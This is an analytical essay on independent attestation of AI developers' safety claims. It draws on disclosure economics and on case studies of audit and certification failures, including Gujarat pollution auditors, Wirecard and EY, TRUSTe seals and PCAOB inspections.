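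Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, reach a similar conclusion about credit ratings. A company has to disclose a rating that investors know exists, because they would otherwise assume the worst. If investors are unsure which ratings exist, the company can choose which ones to disclose. Investors allow for this selection in the price they pay, but the ratings still become less informative and lead to worse investment decisions.

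Developers should therefore announce a review when it starts, before the attester has seen enough to hint at its verdict. The announcement should name the attester, the claim and the expected date. Anthropic has already let METR say publicly that a review was under way. Attesters should also disclose when they refuse to endorse a claim. Where a contract prevents them from naming the developer, they could at least publish a yearly count of the reviews they began, the claims they endorsed and the reviews that ended without a statement. Some reviews will end without a statement for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled model, and the attester should say so where it can.

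What readers can infer from a missing review also depends on who could have obtained one. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a buyer learns something when a seller could have paid for certification but didn't, and nothing when the buyer would have had to pay. Similarly, readers can reasonably ask why a developer chose not to commission a review, but they learn nothing about a model if a government institute didn't test it because it lacked staff.

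### Two attesters with the same data

Larkfield might also publish endorsements from two strict attesters. If their mistakes were independent, they would both approve about 2 of the 200 unsound claims and 722 of the 800 sound ones, so the reader could be 99.7% confident that a claim they both endorsed was sound.

But both attesters may have worked from data that Larkfield supplied. Suppose that each attester approves 16 of its 20 unsound claims because the data omit the problem. Both will then approve the same 16 claims, and the reader's confidence rises only to 97.8%, barely more than the 97.4% that one strict endorsement would justify.

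Readers should not treat two attesters who saw the same developer-supplied data as independent, even if they are separate organizations with different clients, because an omission in that data could mislead both. A second attester adds more if it redoes the count from the raw logs, picks its own sample or tests the model itself.

### Why a developer with good evidence should show it

Economists have asked why anyone with a good product would keep its quality secret. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many are in each box and can leave the label blank or state a minimum below the true number, but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have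 written "at least seven". If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to label every box accurately, even if no law requires it.

Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year. Economists call the process unravelling, because the seller with the best product discloses first, then the next best has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. If unravelling worked for AI, the public could treat every unexplained gap in a risk report as bad news. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, few of which fit AI developers well.

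| Assumption | Does it fit AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | No. A model can be safe from one kind of misuse and open to another |
| Sellers have complete, private knowledge of their quality | Partly. Developers know more than outsiders but can misjudge their own models |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. It can help attackers and competitors |
| Competing sellers don't act strategically towards each other | No. A few leading developers watch each other closely |
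| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Partly. Much of the benefit of safety goes to people who aren't customers |
| Buyers are all alike | No. A hospital and a legislator worry about different things |
| Buyers draw rational conclusions from silence | Doubtful |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | No. Experts disagree about how dangerous the models are |

A seller can exploit the first of these failures by choosing what to talk about. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows a lower lifetime cost for one model of furnace. A sensible buyer would ask what the chart leaves out. Suppliers in AI markets can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks, according to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026).

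Buyers often don't assume the worst when a seller withholds information, though Grossman expects them to. Dranove and Jin describe the US market for salad dressing, where many producers of higher-fat dressings didn't disclose the fat content until a law required it. The fattiest dressings then lost significant sales, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about them. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety claims get very little feedback, because the catastrophes in question are rare or have never happened.

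Every company in an industry may also prefer to stay silent. Dranove and Jin use the theory to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose long-term harm, even if its brand was less harmful than others, since disclosure could reduce demand for all cigarettes. The developer of the safest AI model might want to withhold its evidence for the same reason if that evidence made the entire technology look dangerous.

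### When disclosure is costly or dangerous

Grossman's result changes quickly once disclosure has a cost. Suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and that an honest label costs the seller the price of 10 apples. A seller with 20 apples gains nothing by labelling the box, because after paying for the label the seller would keep the price of 10 apples. Buyers would pay that much without a label, since unlabelled boxes hold between 0 and 20 apples and 10 on average. Only sellers with more than 20 apples use labels. If a label costs as much as 40 apples, only sellers with more than 80 use one, and if it costs as much as 50, nobody does.

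Publishing the evidence behind a safety claim could make an attack possible. When the expected harm is large, responsible and careless developers both stay silent, so readers can't fairly hold silence against either. An attestation can reduce the expected harm, because the developer shows the evidence to one outsider under controlled conditions. Likewise, if sellers lose 5 apples by disclosing instead of 40, every seller with more than 10 should come forward, and silence becomes a bad sign again. A developer may have a good reason not to publish dangerous evidence, but that reason doesn't explain refusing a secure outside review.

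Competition also gives laboratories a reason to withhold warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with verified evidence that its own AI has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In the model, the most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

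In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence warn the public, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders, reporting rises to about 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size. Ding recommends finding out what developers hold back by comparing their voluntary warnings with mandatory, confidential evaluation logs held by an oversight body or a third-party evaluator.

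A duty to publish everything could make developers less willing to look for problems. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings. Sellers who know their product is bad can also pass as sellers who never checked. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-maximising certifier would design its service so that only some sellers learn their own quality, which leaves the market with partial disclosure. An AI attester should therefore report whether the developer ran the relevant tests, because a developer with no bad results to disclose may not have looked for any.

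### What a monopoly certifier would reveal

An attester's own interests may not favour informing the public. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose a single certifier of the apple boxes announces that it will certify any box that meets a trivial standard. If buyers assume that an uncertified box is empty, every seller needs the certificate. Buyers expect 50 apples in a certified box, the average of all boxes, so the certifier can charge almost the value of 50 apples and every seller will still pay. If it revealed exact numbers instead, its best single fee would be the value of 25 apples. Only sellers with more than 50 apples would pay, so the certifier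 would earn the value of 12.5 apples per box on average. It therefore earns more from a certificate that gives buyers no new information.

Lizzeri's result depends on a single profit-seeking certifier and on sellers who already know their quality and can't change it. But AI developers can make their models safer, and *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that when quality depends on the producer's effort, a certifier has to reveal information to give producers a reason to improve. AI developers can also choose among several attesters, not all of which seek a profit. The result would fit better if a law required every developer to buy an opinion from the only approved firm.

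Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition also lets sellers shop around for a favorable one, and Dranove and Jin conclude that its overall effect is ambiguous. Adding more attesters is safest if readers can see which ones a developer approached.

A bare pass or fail doesn't prove that a certifier is exploiting its position. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety, typically keep exact results confidential. The paper also compares the voluntary US Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the expected energy use and cost. An AI attester that publishes only a pass should explain what would have caused a fail, so that readers can tell whether the standard was trivial.

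### The reasons stay behind

Even a very strict attester's endorsement doesn't give readers the reasons for it, and other experts need those reasons to find the attester's mistakes. In Grossman's version of this problem, a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might have to give the patient four years of medical training. Saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is much quicker, but the patient can't easily check it. Another ulcer specialist could follow the full explanation and might find something wrong with it, but would have nothing to examine in an endorsement.

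Suppose an argument contains a serious mistake and the attester's team has an 80% chance of finding it. If 50 outside experts could read the argument, and each had an independent 10% chance of noticing the mistake, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of them noticed it. Experts with similar training miss some of the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller. But outsiders may catch even simple errors that an attester misses, such as the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey that METR at first repeated.

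Published arguments also become more credible by surviving criticism. Suppose that critics who could read Larkfield's evidence would find a fatal flaw in 70% of unsound claims within a year, and would never wrongly refute a sound one. If nobody finds a flaw within a year, a reader who started out 80% confident in the claim should be about 93% confident. That is more than the lenient attester's endorsement would justify. If the evidence is secret, a year without criticism should barely change the reader's confidence, because critics could not read the evidence.

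Readers also need to know the reasons for an endorsement so they can tell when it is out of date. Suppose Tern endorsed Larkfield's claim because the model kept failing at one laboratory step, and a new machine then made that step easy. A biologist who knew Tern's reason would see that the endorsement no longer held, but a reader who had only the endorsement would go on trusting it. Yet Tern may have to keep even that reason secret, because an attacker who knew which step it was could look for help with it elsewhere.

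## How attestations have misled and which remedies have been tested

Outside reviews of AI safety claims are too recent to have much of a track record, but auditors and certifiers in other fields have misled the public often enough to show how it happens. Their failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Auditors who depend on the client

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which some plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

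The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 on average, probably too little to cover the sampling and laboratory work.
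- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the ordinary system. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Auditors seem to have invented passing figures that were close enough to the limit to look plausible.

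False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

Plants under the new system then cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in plants under the ordinary system. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of that gap. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. An honest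 attestation of an AI safety claim will likewise change a developer's behaviour only if someone with power over the developer acts on it.

METR refuses payment, which avoids the most obvious form of dependence. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find. This removes the reward for a single favourable finding, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues argue that a reputation for leniency helped auditors in Gujarat win business.

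METR still depends on developers in other ways. It accepts free use of their models, even for its own research and engineering, and OpenAI counts such use as a form of compensation. It also needs their permission to see anything confidential. METR partnered with developers on 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Donors could replace a lost fee, but not access to unreleased models or a developer's internal records.

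The Gujarat experiment also relied on an engineer being able to return to the same chimney ten days later and take the same measurement. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so a second team would have to repeat particular pieces of the attester's work, such as counting the successful attacks in a log.

### Documents supplied by the client

An auditor can also go wrong by accepting what the client hands over. Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. The accounting firm EY gave Wirecard's accounts unqualified opinions for nearly a decade. According to the European markets regulator ESMA, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. It became insolvent the same month.

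Between 2016 and 2018, EY's auditors reportedly relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and an outside trustee to confirm funds at OCBC, a bank in Singapore (Fortune, 2020, citing the Financial Times). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. According to The Irish Times (2024), EY failed for several years to request crucial account information from the bank. A review for the German parliament also found that EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances about several key questions.

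KPMG, a rival firm, found no bank documents for those years in a special audit. The NZ Herald reported that Alexander Geschonneck, who led that audit, told German MPs the work was "not rocket science". Asking a bank to confirm a balance directly to the auditor costs very little.

Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. People with direct knowledge of the investigation told the press that the oversight body had found negligence, some of it gross, but no criminal intent. EY said it disagreed with some of the findings. It has also said it "deeply regrets" not finding the fraud sooner.

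AI attesters often rely on the developer's documents too, as METR did with Anthropic's estimates of effective compute and its summary of the staff survey. METR told readers when it was relying on Anthropic's word, while readers of Wirecard's accounts saw only a clean opinion. Disclosure lets readers discount a conclusion, but it doesn't make the underlying figure more likely to be right.

An AI attester usually can't check the developer's claims with an outside source, as Wirecard's auditors could with the bank, because most of the evidence exists only in the developer's systems. But a few outsiders hold useful records. A cloud company knows how much computing power it supplied, a contracting firm knows what access its workers had, and another evaluator knows what it found, which is why METR asked to speak to Apollo Research. The attester should get these records directly from whoever made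 them. Wirecard's trustee was also an outsider, yet its documents described accounts that the bank said did not exist.

### Weak applicants looking for a seal

A company that people distrust may gain more from a certificate than one they already trust, so a certificate that is easy to get can end up marking the worse companies. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this among websites that displayed TRUSTe's privacy seal, which cost up to $7,999 a year.

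Edelman checked TRUSTe's members against the findings of SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

In Edelman's sample of roughly half a million popular websites, SiteAdvisor judged 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without one. Visitors would therefore have done better to treat the seal as a mild warning. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

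TRUSTe did little to remove bad members. Edelman cites a TRUSTe fact sheet that lists two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change its practices. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

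TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion when an early version appeared. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every certified site had to make changes first. This is compatible with Edelman's figures because TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor judged different things. A site could meet TRUSTe's privacy rules and still bundle spyware with its downloads or send hundreds of emails a week, the practices its visitors most wanted to avoid.

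The seal also became less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman used recent behaviour as a proxy for past behaviour, so the early figures are approximate. The trend fits the theory that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less respectable companies then paid to use.

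A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in detail, and only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample failed. Three failures are too few to conclude with statistical confidence that its seal was informative. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

AI developers do not fit this pattern so far. METR's reviews take weeks of a developer's time and end in published criticism, so a careless company has little reason to want one. Of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute compared, three mentioned no outside testing, and these had, if anything, chosen to go without attestation. A label that is easy to get, such as "independently assessed", could attract careless companies, especially if customers or regulators began asking for it without asking what the assessor had examined.

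### Poor work behind a clean opinion

Some auditors are independent and ask for the right evidence, but don't do enough with it. PCAOB inspectors check the files of selected audits for this each year. Their most serious category of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed.

An audit deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. An auditor who never confirms a bank balance has done deficient work even if the money is there. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

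| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Fault rates are often higher at smaller firms and in specialised audits. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports problems in 39% of all audits inspected in 2024 and in nearly half of those inspected in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

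These auditors have detailed standards, professional licences and the prospect of an inspection. AI attesters have none of these, so they are unlikely to make fewer mistakes. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for them yet, because the field has not agreed how much evidence a safety claim needs. Until it does, an attester can at least avoid claiming more than its work supports. It can honestly draw a limited conclusion from thin evidence if it describes that evidence, but drawing a confident one would be the equivalent of a Part I.A deficiency.

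### Reports that may have been mass-produced

In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 security reports, of faking much of the process. In *Delve*, the group alleged that the start-up hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further claims that audit conclusions were written before the review period ended and that controls were marked as effective although evidence was missing.

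Delve denies this. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the "pre-filled evidence" in the accusations consisted of standard templates.

The accusers also supplied the most striking numbers. According to Cyber Matters, they found that 493 of 494 leaked reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, and that all 259 reports covering a period of time recorded no security incidents. Shared wording is weak evidence on its own, since professional standards prescribe much of what an auditor writes. The lack of incidents is more or less suspicious depending on how common reportable incidents are. If each company had a 1% chance of one, there would be a 7% chance that none of the 259 had any. At 2%, that chance would fall to about 0.5%. The claim about timing would be the most damaging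 if true, because an auditor can't know whether a control worked throughout a period that has not ended.

The arrangement carries a risk even when nobody cheats, because the software company that prepares a client's evidence may also have a business relationship with the auditor who judges it. KPMG, which competes for audit work, warns buyers to check for such ties and cites the accounting profession's journal on the danger of undue influence and self-interest.

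Buyers can make poor reports easier to sell. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on. If the customer only needs a report on file, the seller gains little from making it accurate.

METR's reviews would be hard to mass-produce because the reviewers challenge specific sentences in a developer's report. This specificity could become a weaker safeguard if laws required hundreds of attestations a year, and AI systems can now write convincing details about work that nobody did. A second team that repeated a few randomly chosen tests would catch fabricated work more reliably than a reader looking for suspicious prose.

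### Readers who hear more than the attester said

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks auditors promise and what they actually promise. Many people assume that an auditor looks for every fraud and will warn them if a company is about to fail, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material error. Auditors sometimes blame this gap for criticism they deserve. Wirecard's investors, for example, could reasonably expect EY to establish that €1.9 billion existed.

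The going-concern warning is a good test of what readers can expect from attestations. US auditors give one when they have substantial doubt that a company can keep operating for another year. Research on US bankruptcies has generally found that only about half of the listed companies that failed had received one in their last audit report. Most companies that receive a warning survive the following year.

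Auditors' warnings can be informative even with a record that sounds this poor. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 companies are going to fail, and that auditors warn about five of those and 45 others. One in ten of the companies with a warning then fails, compared with about one in 190 of the rest. A warning should therefore greatly increase an investor's concern, but its absence doesn't guarantee that a company will survive, since half of the failures in this example come without one.

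Readers of AI attestations can make similar mistakes, such as treating a narrow test as evidence of general safety, and developers can encourage them. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version that did not refuse harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores are useful evidence about one ability in the scenarios they tried. They don't show whether OpenAI's filters work, but a reader who learns only that "outside experts assessed the biological risk" could easily think the assessment covered that too. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or company from one part of it.

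Developers can also mislead readers with an accurate paraphrase. The invented developer Larkfield could truthfully announce that "independent experts confirmed our filter blocks more than 90% of attacks" and leave out that Tern rejected Larkfield's conclusion about the risk. US securities law addresses a related problem by requiring a company to get its auditor's written consent before using the auditor's report in share offering documents. An AI attester could ask for the same right over any summary that uses its name, and supply its own short summary that includes its main reservation.

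Attestations can also become outdated as models change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want it to lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds. They propose new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated checks on whatever changes fastest. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk, so anyone still citing METR's March review of Claude Opus 4.6 as a verdict on Anthropic's models in general would have presented the risk as lower than Anthropic itself did.

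### What the remedies achieved and what they cost

Only the Gujarat experiment used a randomly chosen comparison group to test third-party assignment, pooled fees and re-checks, and it tested all three together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. An assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the work. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing the extra work. And if plants still choose their auditors, lenient auditors can expect more business.

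Some separate evidence supports paying bonuses for accuracy. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system when the bonuses began, but the researchers did not introduce them at random, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including extra audit work, re-checks and some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300 per plant, but call these figures far from definitive. They also caution that the effect could fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

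Re-checking AI audits looks affordable. If a second team fully repeated one audit in five, the average cost per audit would rise by a fifth, which is $60,000 to $120,000 for a basic audit, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The team could reduce this by repeating only the most important tests. The bigger drawback is that every re-check gives more people access to the developer's confidential evidence.

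Random assignment would be harder for AI because only a handful of organisations can review a safety case for an advanced model, whereas 42 audit firms were working in the two regions of Gujarat in the first year. A regulator might have to choose from the two or three that understood the subject and had no conflict of interest. Pooled fees would avoid that problem. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that someone else controls, although a nonprofit such as METR would still depend on developers for access unless the law guaranteed it.

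Rotation alone is a weaker remedy. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and ordinary auditors still produced those false readings. Nobody compared plants with and without the limit, so the limit may have prevented worse misreporting. But if the client picks the next auditor, every candidate still has a reason to please the client. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported compulsory rotation of audit firms when Congress debated reform in 2002, but Congress did not enact it.

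Rotation also means losing an auditor's knowledge of the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. This probably applies to AI too, because METR has drawn on evidence from earlier work with Anthropic when reviewing later reports. A developer could keep one attester for several years and have a different one re-examine part of the work each year.

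Liability should make attesters careful, but the Wirecard case shows how slowly it can work. The Irish Times reported that EY's civil liability would be capped at €4 million, about 0.2% of the missing money, without a finding of criminal intent. Investors and Wirecard's administrator have sued for billions. In October 2026, more than six years after the collapse, Germany's top civil court ended a model case against EY as inadmissible, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The ruling was procedural. Schebitz (2026) explains in *Wirecard* that claims against an auditor did not fall under the old law on such cases. Investors' lawyers now plan to resume their individual lawsuits. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former managers has taken four years, and dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court expects to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

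EY may have suffered more from the regulator and its clients. The regulator fined it only €500,000 but barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. EY also lost a significant share of its business with Germany's largest companies.

Certifiers often try to avoid liability. TRUSTe said in its terms that the public should not rely on its certificates, although that reliance was their only purpose. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. For AI, a large consultancy could insure itself against such claims, but one lawsuit might force a small nonprofit to close. Fear of lawsuits could also lead attesters to write statements too cautious to be informative. A moderate cap on liability, with no protection for deliberate falsehood, would reduce both problems. The German cap was probably too low to do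 much beyond that.

Public inspection has the most encouraging numbers. The combined deficiency rate for the four largest US audit firms was 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But these figures have no comparison group, and the inspectors have changed.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the last drop is implausibly large. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, and the post puts the odds of EY's improvement arising by chance at 1 in 6,000. By then the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings privately before publication. The post acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative,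 because the law keeps the process confidential. The public therefore can't tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient, and has to trust the inspectors much as it trusts the auditors.

Other parts of the system are less public or less strict than they sound. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG that it can publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but clients may never hear about them. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, while its financial penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

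Brundage and colleagues want a similar inspector for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an attester's accreditation. It would need staff who could read the most sensitive evidence, which would make it expensive and another possible source of leaks. It would also need a budget and a board that one administration could not easily replace. But with only a few dozen attestations a year, it could inspect every one rather than a sample and publish the results for each attester by name.
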